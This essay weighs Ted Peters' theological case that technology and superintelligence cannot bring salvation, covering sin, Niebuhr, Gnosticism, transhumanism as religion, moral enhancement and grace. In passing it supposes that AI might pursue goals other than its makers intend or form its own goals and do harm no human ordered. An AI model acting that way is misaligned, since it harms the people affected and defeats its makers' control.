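Peters objects to uploading itself as well as to the immortality it promises. In his comments after the Fowler interview, he finds "no consonance" between cybernetic immortality and the resurrection of the dead. A Christian who followed him could accept a much longer life in the body, but not leaving the body behind through uploading.

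## Why does Peters think technology and greater intelligence cannot save people?

In his 2019 article, Peters traces people's estrangement from God and from one another to sin, the will's turning away from both. Only grace, God's unearned gift, can heal it. His argument against techno-salvation, the belief that technology can deliver what religions call salvation, has four steps:

1. Estrangement comes from what people choose, and not from knowing too little.
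2. Technology adds to people's knowledge and power, and superintelligence would add enormously to both.
3. A sinful will can use that power for evil as readily as for good.
4. Technology therefore cannot end the estrangement, and only grace can.

Everyday experience supports the first step, since a swindler usually knows that fraud is wrong, and a course in ethics might only help him sound honest. For the third step, Peters quotes Brian Patrick Green, who expects AI to serve evil ends "at the bidding of its human masters".

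But some harm comes from ignorance. In *Is AI a Shortcut to Virtue?* (2023), a Patheos column, Peters cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that AI may become very good at achieving "something other than what we really want". The designers could be kind people who made a mistake, and better knowledge might correct it. Peters can admit this because his first step concerns estrangement rather than every kind of harm. He would then also have to admit that greater intelligence could remove a great deal of suffering without reducing sin.

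The fourth step is a larger jump, because the first three show only that knowledge and power are not enough. They don't exclude other remedies, such as a good upbringing, fair laws or a drug that acts on the will itself. Peters rules these out partly from history and partly from Christian teaching.

### Niebuhr's realism

In his view of history, Peters relies on the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who lost faith in technological progress during the economic depression between the two world wars. Niebuhr opposed utopians because he thought the completion of history lay beyond history. He also opposed Christians who cared only about another world, because he thought this completion would fulfil history rather than cancel it. Peters agrees with him on both points. He wants Christians to hold up a far better world as a goal, but he denies that sinful people can reach it unaided. He also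 quotes Niebuhr on humanity's "proud and premature efforts to escape finiteness", a description that fits the campaign against death.

The wars showed that technically advanced societies could organise killing on an industrial scale, but not that only God could have improved those societies. Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, mentions records suggesting that violence fell and civil liberties improved as governments grew more powerful. If so, courts and police do some good without curing anyone's will. Peters could answer that a law may stop a thief from stealing without making him honest. That is a fair answer about salvation, but many transhumanists would be satisfied with reducing theft.

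### Love above intelligence

Peters thinks transhumanists give intelligence the place that belongs to love. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), he writes that intelligence has "no built-in moral compass", whereas love directs people towards God, their neighbour's welfare and the common good.

In the 2019 article he went further and wrote that more love brings more compassion, peace and harmony at any level of intelligence. That claim is too strong. Many of the doctors who once bled feverish patients cared about them, but their care did not make the treatment work. Love can still rank higher than intelligence because it supplies the aim and intelligence only the means, which is enough for Peters' argument.

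Cannon also considers compassion essential, because he thinks the power to destroy will probably keep spreading to more people, who will then stagnate or destroy themselves unless they grow more compassionate. He concludes that any superhumanity that arises will probably be more compassionate than we are. Peters could accept most of this, because Cannon claims only that the survivors would need compassion, not that intelligence produces it. But Cannon defines compassion as the capacity to help others achieve their goals or to refrain from thwarting them. Wary rivals who kept a truce might meet that definition, and Peters means much more by love.

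### Is evolution heading towards intelligence?

Peters also questions the reason some transhumanists give for their optimism. Kurzweil treats technological progress as a continuation of biological evolution, with the same built-in purpose of greater intelligence. Simon Young calls the further evolution of humanity through biotechnology "not only possible, but inevitable". Young also thinks people have an innate "will to evolve" and concludes that they ought to foster it, but he does not explain how this duty follows from the supposed fact.

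Peters mostly calls the assumption of progress questionable without giving a biological argument. Russell Blackford, an atheist, gives one in his Metanexus reply. He says natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces efficiently in its environment. Very complex organisms may emerge given enough time, but biologists have no reason to think that average complexity must rise or that later organisms are superior to earlier ones. Cannon holds that selection makes evolution partly predictable, though a predictable process need not have a purpose.

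Peters is therefore right about Kurzweil and Young. But as Blackford points out, transhumanists don't need Kurzweil and Young's theory. A surgeon can fit a memory implant because the patient wants a better memory, without assuming that better memory is also a goal of the universe.

### A new Gnosticism?

The Gnostics were religious groups of the early Christian centuries. Peters takes his definition from the historian Jaroslav Pelikan, who wrote that they taught "the cosmic redemption of the spirit through knowledge". They believed that a divine spark had fallen into darkness and lay smothered inside each person until a redeemer brought secret knowledge. Peters compares the spark to human intelligence and the redeemer to the Singularity. By 2024 he was calling the mistake he saw in both Gnosticism and transhumanism the "gnostic fallacy", the belief that more knowledge cures human ills.

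The comparison with Gnosticism fits uploading well but medicine badly. Moravec hopes for a mind without a trace of its old body, much as many Gnostics hoped to free the spirit from matter. De Grey wants to repair the body's cells so that people can live in their bodies for a thousand years, which someone who thought of the body as a prison would be unlikely to want.

Transhumanists also differ from Gnostics in that they mostly want intelligence so that they can make things, such as drugs and computers, whereas Gnostics believed that learning the secret itself saved them. A researcher commits the fallacy Peters describes by expecting cleverer people to stop being cruel, but not by expecting cleverer scientists to cure Alzheimer's disease.

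### Is transhumanism already a religion?

Peters says yes, and lists what he finds in it:

- a dogma about the purpose of evolution;
- a doctrine that technological progress leads to greater good;
- trust in the saving power of enhanced intelligence;
- an eschatology, or teaching about final destiny, that ends with the immortal posthuman.

He also cites the theologian Paul Tillich's view that religion is the substance of culture, so a movement that makes ultimate claims can be religious even without a church. Peters cares most about whether transhumanism is a healthy religion, and he thinks it isn't, because it "promises more than it can deliver".

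Others reach the same classification for different reasons. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász follow the psychologist William James in treating religion as a set of experiences that shape a person's identity, including access to hidden knowledge. Cannon says that a shared sense of beauty functions as religion when it stirs a community to strenuous effort. He finds secular transhumanists' denials "too stern, and revealing". A few transhumanists have founded religions. Martine Rothblatt started the Terasem movement in 2004, with the beliefs that death is optional and God is technological, and Giulio Prisco started the Turing Church in 2010.

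Peters' list describes Kurzweil accurately, but not the minimal transhumanism that Blackford defends, which holds that enhancing human capacities by technology is desirable, within limits. That idea includes no dogma about evolution and no final destiny. The broader definitions, by contrast, include too much, since they would also count many political movements as religions.

None of the four steps requires transhumanism to be a religion, but whether it is one matters for Peters' separate charge of idolatry. In October 2025, he wrote of the temptation to make an idol of technological progress. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026), he describes this idolatry as "tacit worship of technology" combined with a hope that technology will save us. The charge fits people who have that hope, but not someone who only wants a better memory.

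### What Peters has said about AI

In 2019 Peters asked whether AI was really intelligent and answered "Not yet." He said that no AI could match human intelligence and that no computer could leap to an insight. He also said there was "nobody home" in a computer, meaning that it had no sense of self or agency and did not set goals or embrace values. In the 2023 column he again denied that AI was intelligent, because nobody had built a machine that could perform every task a human brain can.

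The claim about context is now false, and Peters has published a small counterexample himself. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, a 2026 newsletter post, he says his son wanted a personalised number plate for a car the family calls Toaster and asked Claude, an AI model, about "TOSTR". Claude replied that it "reads well". To answer sensibly, a system has to work out how other drivers would read those five letters.

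The claim about insight is also out of date, because AI systems now solve research problems that had defeated experts. They match or beat skilled people at much intellectual work, so it is no longer accurate to say flatly that no AI matches human intelligence. AI agents pursue goals through long tasks, although people usually set the goals. Whether a computer could have a conscious self is still an open question.

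Peters' tone has changed. In the brief *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (2024, revised 2025), Molhoek and Peters compare AI to a little engine that has climbed a hill and is about to roll down "at unstoppable speed". In the post *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026), Peters reports the theologian Paul S. Chung's view that language models have brought superintelligence close, and concludes that it is realistic to speculate about posthumans. Yet he also agrees with Mercer, a scholar of religion, that technological progress "cannot save us from our sinful condition".

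He can keep that conclusion because none of the four steps depends on machines being stupid. The first is about human beings. The second and third become more pressing as AI improves, because a bad person can do more damage with a more powerful machine.

Peters' doubt that superintelligence will arrive does depend on the old picture. So does his view that technology is only a tool, since an AI that formed its own goals could do harm that no human had ordered. In the 2023 column, Peters extends his argument to such a machine, saying that sinful people cannot create a "sinless superintelligence". That may be true, but people often make things that are more reliable than they are, such as clocks. A machine could be less cruel than its makers without being sinless.

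### Who would choose the highest good?

Peters' 2024 claim that choosing a superintelligence's highest good would be "a religious act" is partly well founded. Bostrom has long argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not lead a machine to the right goal.

But the Bostrom passage that Peters cites is poor support. It describes a "Hail Mary" approach, and Peters takes the name to mean that the goal is comprehensive. A Hail Mary is a desperate long pass in American football, and Bostrom's plan is similarly a last resort. An AI's makers would try to get it to follow the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse. They would be handing over the choice of a highest good, and even that attempt might fail.

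Peters also has to use the word "religious" very broadly here. If citizens voted that AI should serve human health and freedom, Peters could call their vote religious because it treats something as ultimate, but they could cast it without believing in God. In 2022 Peters welcomed Bostrom's "Common Good Principle", under which any superintelligence must benefit everyone and serve "widely shared ethical ideals", and an atheist could accept that principle too. Peters has shown that choosing a machine's ultimate purpose is not an engineering problem, but he has not shown that the choice requires a religion.

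### Do transhumanists already know this?

Blackford was answering a 2008 essay in which Peters called transhumanists naive. Peters had argued that they expect the future to grow out of the present, and that this expectation depends on a naive doctrine of progress. Blackford denies that it depends on such a doctrine, because someone can believe that the future has only natural causes and still fear that it will be dreadful. He says transhumanists take for granted that inventions can be misused for "spiteful or malevolent purposes", and he cites Bostrom's work on human extinction as evidence that they study the danger.

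A more recent example comes from Peters' newsletter. In *Technological Salvation?* (2026), he discusses two essays by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In the first, from 2024, Amodei imagines AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions out of poverty within five to ten years. In the second, from January 2026, he describes what could go wrong. Peters assigns the first essay to the utopian side of the debate and the second to its critics. Because Amodei wrote both, they support Blackford's point that an optimist can also see the risks.

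Some transhumanists are less careful and evidently did need Peters' reminder. Hughes, a member of the movement, admits that transhumanists are "torn" between an Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress and the knowledge that each new technology may bring as many risks as benefits.

Blackford also thinks Peters is too gloomy about human nature. In the 2008 essay, Peters cited computer viruses as evidence of a human urge to destroy. Blackford replies that most computer users regard virus writers as pests. He sees nothing sinful in self-interest that stays within fair rules, and he doubts that society could exist if people were as bad as Peters suggests.

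Peters doesn't need to claim that people usually turn inventions to evil, though this is a good answer to anyone who does. One person can write a virus that damages millions of computers, so the decency of most people protects us less as tools become more powerful. Peters also means more than malice by sin. He thinks a peaceful, law-abiding person who ignores God is still estranged from God, while Blackford sees nothing in this that needs a cure.

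### Could engineers work on the will itself?

Moral enhancement, which would make people morally better rather than more intelligent, is a more awkward proposal for Peters. He took it up in the Handbook chapter. The book's table of contents lists a heading there called "Can We Genetically Engineer Virtuous Living?", followed by one with the same question about deification, the Christian idea of becoming like God by sharing in God's life.

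The philosopher Mark Walker has proposed a Genetic Virtue Program. Genes influence behaviour, so Walker suggests promoting the genes that help people acquire virtues, either by selecting embryos or by engineering fertilised eggs. He intends this to supplement moral education, not replace it.

In the 2023 column, Peters reports that Arvin Gouw considers the plan unscientific and Pelagian, a term that refers to an ancient teaching that people can become good by their own efforts. Peters himself objects that virtue requires a choice, followed by habit, and that no gene, brain chip or AI can make that choice for anyone.

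Walker can agree, because he claims only that genes affect how easily people learn to be good. Larry Arnhart, a political theorist, gives an example in *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?* (2010), on the blog Darwinian Conservatism. Aristotle placed courage between rashness and cowardice. People born very fearful or almost fearless find courage difficult to learn. Changing their temperament would make courage easier to learn, but they would still have to practise it.

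Peters comes close to conceding that the need for choice doesn't separate grace from moral enhancement. He says the Holy Spirit can free people from "inhibiting impulses" and strengthen their resolve, and that once they have chosen a holy life they would welcome any help from technology. If the Spirit can strengthen people's will without making their choices for them, a drug that calmed someone's rage might do so too.

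His doctrine of sin gives him a better reply. In his view, sin is a broken relationship with God as well as bad behaviour, and a drug that made everyone patient and generous would not mend that relationship. This reply protects the fourth step of his argument, but the drug would still weaken the third, because gentler people would be less likely to use their power for evil. How much less likely would depend on who designed the drug, since a tyrant might want it to make people obedient rather than kind.

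### Can God use technology to save people?

Ronald Cole-Turner, a Reformed theologian, challenges the contrast between grace and technology. According to Peters, Cole-Turner thinks that God's transforming presence always reaches people through created things, including technology, but that Christian hope is never limited to what creation can produce by itself. Suppose depression has left a woman unable to care for her children, and medication restores her. On Cole-Turner's view, God may have been at work through the drug.

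Peters reports this idea with approval, and he can do so consistently because the channel of grace is not its source. Christians who receive grace through bread, for example, do not think the baker has saved them. But the idea conflicts with his statement in the 2023 column that enhancement by AI or brain implants "contributes nothing" to holiness. If God can work through created things, an implant might contribute something. In 2024 he says only that superintelligence cannot bring salvation "on its own", which is a safer claim.

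Cannon goes further than Cole-Turner. Peters quotes him in the column *H+ 2* as saying that God "commands us to use science and technology" to help one another attain Godhood. In his Handbook chapter, Cannon adds that transhumanism will do good "only to the extent of grace". Although this sounds close to Peters, Cannon seems to use "grace" to mean real possibilities, beyond our own power, that turn out to match our hopes. He also believes that God became God by natural means and shows people how they might do the same.

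Peters counters this view by quoting the theologian Ian Curran, who says that deification is God's work and is possible only because Christ took on human nature. Cannon thinks God has advanced further than people in a process they can also go through, whereas Peters thinks God created both the process and the people. If Cannon is right, technology might in principle make people divine, and the fourth step of Peters' argument fails. But no discovery about technology could show which of them is right about God.
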